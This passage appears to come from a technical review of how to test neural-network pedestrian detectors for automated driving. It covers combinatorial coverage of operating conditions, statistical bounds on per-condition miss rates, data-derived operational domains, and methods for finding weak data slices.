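Combinatorial testing instead covers every combination of a few attributes at a time. With n attributes of v values each, the number of combinations of t values is

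C(n, t) × vᵗ

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t attributes out of n.

| Attributes combined (t) | Ways to choose them | Combinations for each choice | Total | Contained in one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 16 | 720 | 45 |
| 3 | 120 | 64 | 7,680 | 120 |
| 4 | 210 | 256 | 53,760 | 210 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1 |

Each image contains 45 of the 720 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen images can cover them all. At least 16 are needed, because any two attributes have 16 combinations and each image contains only one of them. Engineers call a set that covers every pair a covering array.

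*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) turns this into a score for an existing dataset, the share of all possible pairs of conditions that occur in it. Its example has three kinds of weather, three road surfaces and two road shapes, which give 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 pairs. An image of a sunny, straight stone road and one of a rainy, curvy tarmac road together contain six pairs, or 29%. Adding an image of a cloudy, curvy mud road brings in three new pairs and raises the score to 43%. A second image of a sunny, straight stone road would not change the score. Engineers can use the score to decide what to record next.

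Recorded driving rarely includes the missing combinations when they are needed, but simulators and image generators can produce them. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) puts the attribute values into a sentence template and uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures from the sentence. When there are too many sentences to use them all, it selects some by combinatorial testing.

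The usual evidence for testing only combinations of two to four attributes comes from conventional software, where such tests find more than 90% of failures, according to empirical work cited in *Requirements-driven Test Generation*. The figure may not apply to learned perception, because programmers often write conditions that involve only a few variables, whereas a neural network's output depends on the whole image at once. Even for software, the paper recommends adding random tests, because a fault can require more attributes than the combinations cover.

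### What coverage shows about performance

Suppose a detector fails only on children in dark clothing at night. A set of 30 images can cover all 720 pairs, but it contains at most 30 of the 64 combinations of age, clothing and light. A test set with 100% pairwise coverage may well not include the combination on which the detector fails.

If a cell, meaning one combination of operating conditions, contains only one test with a child and the detector finds the child, the result is weak evidence that the detector works in those conditions. A detector that misses half of such children would pass that test half the time. The first test therefore moves the cell from unexamined to undecided, and the number of further tests needed is a question of sample size.

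Images within a cell also differ. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that neural networks are brittle, meaning that small changes to the input can change their output. A result on one image is therefore weak evidence about the rest of its cell, which makes it difficult to argue from sampled scenarios that an ODD is sufficiently covered.

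The percentage also depends on how engineers divide the attributes, so it is hard to interpret without the list of attributes and values. If they merge the four values of every attribute into two, the 720 pairs become 180, and the same images score higher. *M³-Test* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about pictures, similarly notes that "two-way coverage" requires different tests depending on whether developers treat an image change as one factor or split it into its type and strength. The paper judges a test set by the failures it exposes. It cites evidence that higher neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that the tests activate, does not always mean more defects found.

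It also gives the same weight to a condition that a car meets daily and one it meets once in ten years. Some methods add expert judgement to correct this. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a method that ranks the factors affecting a lane detector, then generates combinations of the important ones.

Engineers can connect coverage with performance directly by comparing test images with the training data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) divides test images into those whose value combinations all occur in the training data and those with at least one that does not, then compares the network's accuracy on the two groups. If accuracy is much lower on the second group, the missing combinations matter for that network, and engineers have a reason to collect images that contain them. Filling those gaps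 is less urgent if accuracy is similar on both groups.

ISO 34503 requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD, but it does not specify test procedures. It also calls for scenarios outside the ODD, to check that nobody can activate the system where it was not designed to work.

### Where the labels come from

This counting requires every image to have a value for each attribute. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) proposes a written data set specification that lists the attributes, marks which are mandatory and sets rules for checking them.

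- **Sensors and clocks.** A thermometer or rain sensor in the car measures conditions directly. Time and position are enough to calculate the height of the sun.
- **Maps and weather services.** A map gives the road type, number of lanes and speed limit, but it may be out of date where roadworks began this morning. Weather data can miss local conditions: BSI notes that rain varies within seconds and tens of metres, and requires developers to state the period and area over which they measured it.
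- **Human annotators.** People can judge pose, clothing and how much of a pedestrian is hidden. They are slow, and two of them may disagree about whether someone is a teenager or an adult.
- **Vision-language models.** These networks answer questions about an image in words, such as "Is the road wet?" They can label old recordings for an attribute that nobody considered at the time. They may also fail on the dark or blurred images that are difficult for the detector.

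In a simulator, the program that builds the scene already has the values.

A low rate of labelling errors can badly distort the count for a rare condition. In a made-up set of 10,000 images, 100 show rain. An automatic labeller recognises 95 of them but also marks 5% of the 9,900 dry images as rainy, which adds 495. It therefore labels 590 images as rainy, and 84% of those are dry. Engineers who rely on that count will think they have tested rain about six times as much as they have, so they need to check a sample of the labels and correct them.

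### Deriving operating conditions from recorded data

Experts normally write the ODD early in development. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) instead derives it from recordings. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measured conditions, such as speed and altitude. The method also needs the recording resolution of each measurement, and it uses records of conditions outside the ODD if they are available. It then proceeds in five steps.

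1. Set some of the inside records apart for calibration, and merge the rest where they differ by less than the recording resolution, so that an hour of waiting in one place does not count as an hour of varied experience.
2. Place a smooth bump, called a kernel, on each remaining point. Its value αᵢ is 1 at the point and falls toward 0 with distance. Bumps are wide where points lie close together and narrow around isolated ones.
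3. Combine the bumps into one affinity value, α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)). If two points contribute 0.6 and 0.5 at some condition x, its affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
4. Shrink the bumps that reach too far toward known outside points, until each such point has an affinity below a chosen limit.
5. Use the records set apart in step 1 to choose the threshold above which a condition counts as inside. Developers decide in advance what share of genuine conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, for example 10%.

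Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial regions with known boundaries and on the vertical (622,110 points) and horizontal (385,925 points) components of a preliminary aircraft collision avoidance system. They have not tested it on road vehicles. In the aviation tests, over 99% of the conditions that the method accepted belonged to the known ODD. However, with the threshold set for 10% mistaken exclusions, it accepted only 59% and 46% of the test conditions inside that ODD. The 10% applies to new records that resemble the old ones, but many of the test conditions lay in parts of the ODD that the recordings did not cover.

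The kernel method clearly outperformed a simpler method when the region had a hole in it. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points, wrongly accepted 55% of test points in an excluded part of the aviation data. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% after the researchers supplied outside points from that part. On the two-dimensional artificial regions, it came close to the best established statistical method. Christensen and colleagues instead stress the method's combination of properties. The same data always produce the same region, regardless of their order, and every known outside point stays outside it.

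More attributes make the task harder. In a sparse test with five dimensions and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the derived region barely overlapped the true one under the default width rule, with an IoU of at most 0.029. With a narrower width, the IoU reached up to 0.591. Descriptions of street scenes need many more than five attributes, and some of them, such as clothing or road type, are categories rather than values on a scale.

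The derived region shows where data exist, not where driving is safe. If the recordings include a dangerous condition that nobody marked as outside the ODD, the method keeps it inside. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as one piece of evidence to use alongside expert knowledge.

### Attributes that nobody listed

The main objection to all these methods is that a list contains only the conditions someone thought to include. ISO 21448 gives the example of a person on a skateboard. BSI's 2020 taxonomy classes both skateboarders and walking pedestrians as vulnerable road users, so a test set could cover every pair of listed values without including a skateboarder, and the coverage score would not show the gap. Deriving the region from data does not help either if nobody recorded how people were moving.

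One reply is to make the search for attributes more systematic. In the early 1970s, chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team combines each part of a plant with guide words. For a valve, "too much" flow is a deviation to discuss, as *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) explains. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) applies the idea to systems with learned components. CV-HAZOP adapts it to computer vision, with questions about the light, the air, the objects and the camera. A team might ask:

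| Subject | Guide word | Question | Attribute it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | More | What if the sun shines into the lens? | Height and direction of the sun |
| Air | As well as | What if it contains something else? | Fog, spray, smoke |
| Pedestrian | Part of | What if only the legs are visible? | Share of the body hidden |
| Pedestrian | Other than | What if it is a picture of a person? | Posters and printed vehicles |
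| Pedestrian's speed | More | What if the person moves faster than a runner? | Skateboards, scooters |

The reply is partly right, because the fifth question would probably have led to the skateboarder. But someone first had to list speed as a property of a pedestrian. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) notes that the outcome depends greatly on the analysts, that there is no systematic method for adapting guide words to a new field, and that the number of deviations can become unmanageable.

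Another reply is to keep the list of attributes open. BSI requires that developers be able to add attributes, and a failure on the road can reveal a missing one. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception* adds that the world changes, so developers must keep updating the ODD and its tests anyway. Updating works well after a harmless failure, but it offers little protection against a condition that causes a crash the first time it occurs.

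Engineers can test without a list of conditions by choosing encounters at random from real trips. Unlisted conditions then appear about as often as they do on the road, and the failures they cause count toward the overall miss rate. However, the sample can still miss rare conditions. If skateboarders make up one in 100,000 encounters, there is a 90% chance that a random sample of 10,000 contains none.

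ISO 34503 acknowledges that in practice no ODD definition covers every attribute or event in the place of deployment, and therefore advises designers to provide fallback manoeuvres for when the vehicle leaves its ODD. However, the vehicle must first detect that it has left, which it cannot do by checking the ODD definition if the relevant attribute is missing from it.

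## Measuring the error rate in each set of conditions

Suppose a detector finds all 60 pedestrians it encounters on rainy nights. Its observed miss rate is zero, but a detector that misses one pedestrian in 50 would get the same result in about 30% of such tests. Engineers therefore judge a cell (one set of operating conditions) by the range of miss rates that could plausibly have produced its results.

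### Confidence bounds and the number of tests

If encounters are independent and each has the same probability p of a miss, the number of misses k in n encounters follows the binomial distribution. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

The left side is the probability of k or fewer misses. At any miss rate above the bound, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. Summing from i = k to n instead gives the lower bound. Statisticians call these bounds exact because they do not rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when misses are rare.

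If the requirement is a miss rate below 1%, a cell meets it when the upper bound on its miss rate is below 1%. The cell is known to be weak when the lower bound is above 1%, and undecided when 1% lies between the two bounds.

With no misses, the equation simplifies to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Setting p to 1% gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so engineers need 299 encounters without a miss. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the upper bound after n encounters without a miss is roughly 3/n, which engineers call the rule of three. For a limit of one miss in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 such encounters.

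Every miss makes the test longer:

| Misses | Encounters needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 4 | 913 |

In the made-up example that introduced weak regions, the detector missed 4 of 900 pedestrians in daytime rain. That is only 0.4%, but the cell is still undecided because, with four misses, it needs 913 encounters and is 13 encounters short.

A good detector can easily fail a short test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss. Even at 0.1%, the chance is only 74%. Engineers who expect a few misses should therefore plan a larger test and fix its size in advance. If they start with 299 encounters and extend the test to 473 whenever they see one miss, the chance of passing a detector whose true miss rate is exactly 1% rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

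### An average that passes with one weak cell

The following invented results use the 1% requirement and one-sided 95% bounds.

| Conditions | Encounters | Missed | Observed rate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 2,000 | 8 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.7% | Meets the requirement |
| Night, dry | 400 | 20 | 5% | 3.3% | 7.2% | Known weak |
| Night, rain | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 4.9% | Undecided |

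Rainy nights have the lowest observed miss rate but also the fewest encounters. Another 239 encounters without a miss would show that perception meets the requirement in those conditions.

To estimate the overall miss rate, engineers weight each cell by its exposure, the share of real encounters that happen in it. Suppose the shares are 95%, 4% and 1%. With the observed rates for the first two cells and the upper bound for night rain, the result is

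0.95 × 0.4% + 0.04 × 5% + 0.01 × 4.9% ≈ 0.63%

The average miss rate is below 1%, but on dry nights the rate is five times the required limit. Dry nights account for 4% of the encounters and about a third of the expected misses. Good detection at noon does not protect a pedestrian who crosses after dark, so the requirement has to hold in each set of conditions as well as on average.

Even the average of 0.63% may be too low. Using the upper bounds in all three cells raises it to 1.02%. That figure is overly cautious, since the three results are unlikely all to be too low by chance, but it leaves little margin. In a city where the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, the first calculation gives 2.2% for the same detector.

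### Successive frames as independent tests

The binomial formula assumes that trials are independent, but successive camera frames mostly add no new information. Suppose a car passes 30 pedestrians, records 10 frames of each and detects them in every frame. If we treat the 300 frames as independent, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.0%, which narrowly passes, but it rises to 9.5% if we count only the 30 encounters. The larger bound is right if the detector tends to find a given person in every frame or in none. If one person in 50 wears something that makes them undetectable, a sample of 30 people has a 55% chance of including no such person.

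Frames from the same encounter rarely all give the same result, so the effective sample size can lie between the number of encounters and the number of frames. A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ = 0.8, the 300 frames provide about as much information as 37 independent ones. Estimating ρ requires data with some misses, so when there are none, it is safer to count encounters.

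Encounters can also resemble each other, for example when they come from one street on one evening. Patel and Jung therefore counted whole recordings in their lidar study. Staged tests raise the same problem with people. The SMIRK developers' own test had 139,526 images but only two simulated figures, so it gives little evidence about how detection varies from person to person.

### Testing many cells at once

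Ten attributes with four values each form 720 pairs of values. If engineers test each pair for weakness at the 5% level, and every true miss rate is exactly at the limit, they should expect about 36 false alarms. There will be fewer if most pairs are comfortably better than required. Passing a weak pair is the more serious error for safety. Suppose engineers instead pass a pair only if its miss rate is significantly below the limit at the 5% level. If all 720 true miss rates are just above the limit and the samples are large enough to allow a pass, up to about 36 weak pairs will pass by chance.

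The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. At 0.05/720 per cell, the chance of any false pass among all the cells is at most 5%, even when the same encounter counts toward several cells. To pass, a cell then needs 953 encounters without a miss instead of 299.

Engineers looking for weak cells to repair can tolerate a few false alarms, so they can use a less strict method. They test every cell at the 5% level, then retest the flagged cells on new data. Of 36 false alarms, about two would be flagged again. The data must be new because a cell that looked bad by chance will look just as bad in a second analysis of the same encounters.

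### Obtaining reference truth on the road

Engineers can count a missed pedestrian only if they know the pedestrian was there. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* describes a test in which a reference system observes the same real scene as the system under test, and a program compares their results. The comparison shows which objects the tested system missed, which it reported where there were none, which it put in the wrong class, and how far off its estimates of position and speed were. The perception output does not steer the car in this test, so engineers can record the raw sensor data once and run several versions of the software on it.

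Engineers can build the reference in several ways. A test pedestrian can carry a precise satellite positioning receiver, which works in darkness but covers only people who take part in the test. A drone overhead can follow everyone at a junction, though not in heavy rain or under trees. Extra sensors on the test car go wherever it goes, but a parked van that hides a child from the detector will probably hide the child from them too. Human annotators can label recordings from ordinary traffic. They can also play a recording forward until a distant shape becomes recognisable and then mark it in the earlier frames, which the detector cannot do while the car is driving.

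The two systems' clocks also need to be synchronised. At 50 km/h, a difference of 0.1 s between them shifts every position by 1.4 m, enough to make a correct detection look like a miss.

Errors in the reference can make the measured miss rate too low or too high. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 1,000 pedestrians, mostly people in dark clothing, and the annotators overlook 16 of the same 20. The measured miss rate is then 4 in 984, or 0.4%, with an upper bound of 0.93%, so a detector that missed 2% passes. Now suppose a detector misses only 3 of 1,000 pedestrians, but the reference also contains 10 posters labelled as people. The detector correctly ignores the posters, but they count as misses and raise its measured miss rate to 1.3%. More encounters do not help, because the confidence bounds narrow around the wrong value. Engineers have to check a sample of the reference with a second, independent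 method, including places where both the detector and the first reference found nothing.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, published in 2021, found no common method for real-world perception tests. The safety standards it covers leave the details to manufacturers. A draft of UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, calls for rates of missed and false objects as evidence but does not prescribe how to measure them. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping does specify that testers should place small targets, such as pedestrians and motorcycles, near the edges of the required field of view. Simulation would supply perfect labels, but the review still describes real-world tests as essential because simulators have difficulty reproducing how sensors interact with their surroundings.

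### Reliability weighted by the operational profile

The exposure shares in the three-cell example are a coarse operational profile, which is a description of how likely each input is in actual use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the same weighting at a much finer scale. Their measure λ is the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong:

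λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in part i of the input space, and λᵢ is the error rate there. Each part is a patch of nearly identical inputs, far smaller than a cell such as "night, rain". The patches are small because, if every input in a patch has the same true label, one labelled image is enough to score thousands of slightly altered copies without further human work.

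The method has four steps.

1. Measure the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, and make the patches smaller than that.
2. Estimate how likely each patch is by placing a smooth bump on every recorded point and adding the bumps up.
3. Draw random inputs in each patch and count how many the network gets wrong. If a patch contains no labelled point, take the network's own majority answer as the true label. If it contains points with different labels, assume that the network is always wrong there.
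4. Multiply the error rate of each patch by its probability, add the results, and calculate an upper bound from the uncertainty of the estimates.

Dong and colleagues first tried this on artificial datasets of points in a square. In the main example, the smallest distance was 0.004013, so they divided the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 patches, each 0.004 wide.

| Dataset | Error on test data | Average over patches, equal weights | Estimated λ |
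|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense training data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, the weights raise the estimate because many points lie near the boundary between the two classes, where the network makes most of its errors. But λ is still far below the test error. If the test points follow the same operational profile, the test error is itself a direct estimate of λ, so a gap this large needs an explanation. The paper attributes it to the networks' robustness, meaning that their answers rarely change within a patch. The voting rule in step 3 probably also contributes. If a network is consistently wrong throughout an empty patch, the rule treats its wrong answer as correct and counts no errors. The gap is widest for the sparse dataset, as expected if voting were part of the cause.

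The upper bounds also need caution. For the main example, the paper gives an upper bound of 0.490% at 97.5% confidence, almost the same as the estimate. Its formula produces that number only if the values the paper lists as variances are actually standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound is about 0.88%, which is still below the test error.

Several of the method's assumptions are doubtful in driving:

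| Assumption | How driving can break it |
|---|---|
| Successive inputs are independent | Neighbouring frames show the same person |
| The data follow the operational profile | Developers often collect extra examples of rare conditions for training |
| Each patch has one true label | Sparse data or wrong labels lead to patches of the wrong size |
| The network beats random guessing in every patch | It may fail throughout a weak region |
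| Inputs are spread evenly within a patch | Natural changes, such as lighting, follow their own patterns |
| The estimates of probability and error rate are all independent | A shortage of night images makes many of them uncertain together |

Dong and colleagues acknowledge the fourth problem and suggest paying people to label such regions. This problem is the most serious one for finding regions of doubtful performance, because the method is least reliable where the network is worst. The second problem is easier to fix because estimating the profile requires recordings but no labels, so developers can reweight a balanced dataset or update the profile with recordings from vehicles in service.

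Camera images have far too many patches to examine them all, so the researchers compress each image to a few numbers with a second network, estimate the profile in that smaller space, and examine a random selection of patches. The estimate becomes a weighted average, and they treat the choice of patches as the only important source of uncertainty.

They applied this version to two robots that used the object detector YOLOv3. A simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and an oil barrel, and a real ground robot had to recognise five traffic signs. For each robot they compared normal training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with small changes designed to fool it. On the underwater vehicle, adversarial training lowered mean average precision on test data from 0.92 to 0.85, but the estimated reliability improved because the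 network was more robust to small changes. On the ground robot, precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80 overall and from 0.99 to 0.52 for the one-way sign. The researchers conclude that adversarial training can reduce reliability when it lowers accuracy this much. Testing only for robustness could therefore have led to the choice of the worse detector.

The estimates measure only whether the network assigns the right class. Dong and colleagues leave detection timing, localisation and tracking to future work, so λ does not measure the miss rate per encounter needed for a braking requirement.

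### An error estimate for driverless trains

Engineers who want to run freight trains without a driver face a similar task, since a camera must detect obstacles on the track. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, divide the possible images into classes by analysing the trained network's layers. They then test with several large batches of images, each big enough to include every class at least once. With w batches, an average miss rate p̄ and a standard deviation s between batches, the upper confidence limit is

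p̄ + t · s / √w

where t comes from Student's distribution and allows for the small number of batches.

No public dataset of real railway obstacles existed at the time, so their worked example uses invented figures. Ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, give 55 combinations. With three classes of missed obstacle for each combination, there are 165 classes, and another 165 for false alarms. If the network misses obstacles in 2% of images, each class of miss has a probability of about 0.00012. A random sample then needs 52,617 images on average to include every class. In the researchers' trials, 90,000 images were always enough, so they planned five batches of that size, or 450,000 images.

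At the chosen 99.9% confidence level, t is 7.17 for five batches. If the batches differ only by chance, the limit is about 2.15%, close to the assumed 2%, so the sample is large enough to measure the average precisely. The need to reach every class determines the batch size, but the five batches together still contain only about 55 images from each class of miss.

Unlike Dong and colleagues' method, this one needs a true label for every test image but does not rely on the network's own vote. Its classes depend on the network's internal structure, so engineers have to derive them again after retraining. The classes also do not correspond to conditions such as rain or darkness, so it is hard to turn a class with a high error rate into a driving restriction.

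A 2% miss rate would be far too high for a train with one detector. Peleska and colleagues pair each network with a conventional image-processing channel, report an obstacle whenever the two disagree, and combine three such pairs. Assuming the channels fail independently, they calculate fewer than one hazardous failure per 10 million hours for trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. Fog in front of all the cameras would violate that assumption. Stopping at every disagreement is also easier to justify on a railway than on a motorway, where a vehicle that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind.

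### Borrowing evidence from similar cells

Sixty encounters on rainy nights are too few on their own, but engineers also have results from similar conditions. Bayesian pooling uses those results as a starting point, called the prior, and updates it with data from the cell. The beta distribution is a convenient prior for a miss rate. If the prior treats all miss rates as equally likely, the updated distribution after k misses in n encounters is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). Each further miss adds one to the first parameter, and each further detection adds one to the second.

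Suppose the detector has missed 2 of 800 pedestrians in daytime rain, and engineers assume that rainy nights are similar. Adding the 60 night encounters gives Beta(3, 859), with a 95% upper bound of 0.73% on the miss rate, so the rainy-night cell, which was undecided, now passes.

Engineers could equally argue that rainy nights resemble dry nights, where the detector missed 20 of 400. The same 60 encounters then give Beta(21, 441), with a lower bound of 3.1%, so the cell is classed as known weak. Both calculations are correct, but the verdict depends on whether rain or darkness affects the detector more, which is what the test was meant to find out. With the daytime prior alone, the upper bound is 0.78%, so the cell would have passed before anyone tested the detector on a rainy night.

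These examples pool completely, treating two cells as one. Hierarchical models instead use many cells to estimate how much miss rates usually differ, and pull the estimate for a sparsely tested cell only part of the way toward the others. If 50 similar cells all have miss rates near 0.3%, it is reasonable to expect the next one to be close to that. The approach works badly when conditions combine to create a new problem, such as headlights reflecting off a wet road, which happens in neither daytime rain nor dry nights. The model then pulls the bad cell's estimate toward a good average, making the cell look safer than it is.

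Dong and colleagues also note that the prior knowledge such models need is hard to gather for learned components. Pooling is most useful for deciding which cells to test next. If engineers use it to reach a verdict, they should report the unpooled bounds next to the pooled ones so readers can tell how much of the evidence comes from the cell itself.

### Why engineers cannot test every combination

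A full grid of ten attributes with four values each has 1,048,576 cells. Testing every cell with 299 encounters would take 313,524,224 encounters, assuming no misses and no correction for multiple testing. Ordinary driving would not spread encounters evenly across the cells. If a cell accounts for one encounter in 100,000, a fleet needs about 30 million encounters to collect 299 from it.

Testing pairs of values is feasible because each encounter counts toward 45 pairs. If the values are perfectly balanced, 16 × 299 = 4,784 encounters are enough to give every pair 299 encounters. The Bonferroni correction raises the total to 15,248. But a pair that passes can still contain a combination with a high error rate, such as children in dark clothing at night.

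Engineers have to choose where to look more closely, either by searching recorded results for groups with many failures or by steering a simulator toward failures. These searches find failures much faster than random sampling, but they cannot replace it because they pick cases that are likely to fail. If a search produces 50 misses in 200 tests, that does not mean the detector's miss rate is 25%. Dong and colleagues call the search for failures debug testing and the measurement of failure rates assessment testing. Once a search has found a suspicious set of conditions, engineers still need a fresh random sample from those conditions to measure how often the detector fails there.

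## Finding groups of recorded cases where the component fails more often

Suppose a detector misses 500 of the 10,000 labelled pedestrians in a test. Looking through pictures of the 500 misses isn't enough to show that the detector does worse on people in dark clothing. Even if most of the missed pedestrians wore dark clothing, most of those it found may have worn it too. In slice discovery, a program instead sorts all the test cases into groups, called slices, compares their error rates and lists the worst. A weak slice is a group whose cases share describable attributes and whose error rate is well above the average.

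A component can meet its requirement even in a weak slice. If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians on average and 4% of those in the rain, rain is a weak slice, but the detector still meets a requirement to miss no more than 7% in any condition. A detector that misses half of all pedestrians in every condition has no weak slices, although it far exceeds that limit. Engineers therefore treat weak slices as candidates for further tests.

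### Ranking slices by error and size

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, search a table with one row per test case, one column per attribute and a column for the error. Every combination of attribute values defines a slice, such as "child, night". Slices can overlap, and each receives a score:

score = α(ē_S / ē − 1) − (1 − α)(n / |S| − 1)

Here ē_S is the error rate in the slice, ē is the error rate over all cases, n is the number of cases and |S| is the number in the slice. The weight α is between 0 and 1. The first term increases with the slice's error rate relative to the average, and the second lowers the score more for smaller slices. The full dataset scores 0, and SliceLine lists only slices that score above 0 and contain at least 1% of the cases (or 32 cases, if that is more).

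*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) includes two slices of pedestrians from the American driving dataset BDD100K that show how the terms combine. The average error rate is 5.7%, and α is 0.95.

| Slice | Share of pedestrians | Error rate | Error term | Size penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
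| Not blurry, partly hidden | 14.2% | 22.1% | 0.95 × (3.87 − 1) = 2.73 | 0.05 × (7.03 − 1) = 0.30 | 2.43 |
| Not blurry | 34.4% | 12.6% | 0.95 × (2.22 − 1) = 1.16 | 0.05 × (2.90 − 1) = 0.10 | 1.06 |

The smaller slice ranks first because its error rate is much higher. The larger slice would rank first if α were below about 0.71, and at α = 0.5 both slices would score below zero and drop off the list.

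A table with many attributes has too many combinations to score them all, so SliceLine starts with single attribute values and adds conditions one at a time. An added condition can only remove cases, so "child, night" cannot contain more pedestrians or more misses than "child", although its error rate can be higher or lower. From these limits, SliceLine calculates the highest score that any subgroup of a slice could reach. It drops a slice and all its subgroups if they would contain too few cases, or if that highest score is not above zero or is too low to displace a slice already on the list.

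Pruning made a large difference in Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments. When they switched off pruning and the removal of duplicates, the search ran out of memory on a small table of salaries after combinations of four attributes. With both switched on, a cluster of computers took under 45 minutes to search combinations of up to six attributes in 192 million rows of advertising data. None of their datasets contained images.

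The pruning never discards a slice that belongs on the list, but the score can exclude a dangerous one. Suppose the 10,000 pedestrians with 500 misses include 100 children at night, and the detector missed 20 of them. That is a 20% miss rate, four times the average. With the weight α at 0.95, the score is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 99 = −2.1, and SliceLine leaves the group out. At this weight, a slice must contain more than 5.3% of all the misses to score above zero, however high its error rate. At 0.99, the same group would score 2.0. Engineers looking for rare but dangerous conditions should therefore repeat the search with several weights.

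SliceFinder, an earlier method that Sagadeeva and Boehm describe, prefers slices with few conditions. Once a broad slice qualifies, it skips the narrower slices inside it, which can hide a small group with a much higher error rate. However, it tests whether errors are significantly more frequent inside a slice than outside it, and it limits false discoveries. SliceLine's ranking has no such test. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that large minimum slice sizes and manual inspection make false discoveries unlikely. Their argument is less convincing for a slice of 32 pedestrians at the top of a list of thousands, because comparing so many slices makes a chance result likely.

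### Clustering images by a network's internal representation

Camera images usually come without a table of attributes, so several methods use embeddings instead. An embedding is the list of numbers a network converts an image into before it produces an answer, and similar images tend to have similar lists.

Spotlight takes embeddings from the last layers of the network under test and looks for a region where errors concentrate. DOMINO and SVM-FD take embeddings from CLIP, a vision-language model that places an image close to text describing it. DOMINO fits overlapping clusters to the embeddings and the errors together. SVM-FD uses a support vector machine, an algorithm that finds a boundary between two classes, to separate correct from incorrect results, and takes the direction across that boundary as a direction of failure. DOMINO and SVM-FD also generate captions for their groups, but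 people have to describe the groups Spotlight finds.

These methods can find a weakness that nobody listed as an attribute, but someone still has to work out what the images in a group have in common. Gannamaneni and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes. An image classifier had to recognise each portrait as a person and failed on 5.6%. The researchers ran SliceLine on the reliable attribute labels and used the result as a reference. The slices where the classifier performed worst all involved hats. It often classified these portraits as "artifact", probably because it focused on the hat instead of the face.

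The table compares the top group from each clustering method with the five weakest reference slices. Overlap is calculated like IoU, but using image counts instead of areas.

| Method | Images in top group | Error rate | Overlap with reference slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 11,726 | 62% | 0.13 to 0.24 |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 0.31 to 0.32 |
| SVM-FD | 2,642 | 43% | 0.11 to 0.16 |

All three groups have high error rates, but an engineer could do little with them. DOMINO put 64% of all errors into one group and gave it captions such as "a band photo of a person", which do not mention hats. SVM-FD's caption, "a photo of a person wearing a hat", is correct but leaves out the second attribute, such as gender, that made some hat wearers harder to recognise than others. Gannamaneni and colleagues also inspected sample images from each top group and found it hard to tell what set the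 group apart.

The low overlap scores partly result from how the researchers designed the comparison. Their reference contains only slices that the chosen attributes can describe, so a method that found a real weakness those attributes can't describe would also score badly. They accept that clustering could complement their own approach if its descriptions improved.

### The Systematic Weakness Detector

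The Systematic Weakness Detector first creates the missing table of attributes and then searches it with SliceLine. For pedestrians, it works as follows.

1. Engineers choose attributes from an ontology of pedestrians. The driving experiments used age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and blur. Size came from the labelled boxes, and for BDD100K the dataset itself supplied occlusion, meaning whether something hides part of the person.
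2. A program cuts each pedestrian out of the image and discards those that cover few pixels.
3. CLIP compares each cut-out with a description of every possible value, such as a young or an adult person, and assigns the closest one.
4. A person checks 60 cut-outs for each value. The share that CLIP labelled correctly is the label's precision.
5. SliceLine searches the table twice, first with the observed error rates and then with rates corrected for wrong labels. The program merges the two lists.

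The experiments combined at most two attributes. For BDD100K and Cityscapes, a German dataset of street scenes, a slice needed an error rate at least 1.5 times the average.

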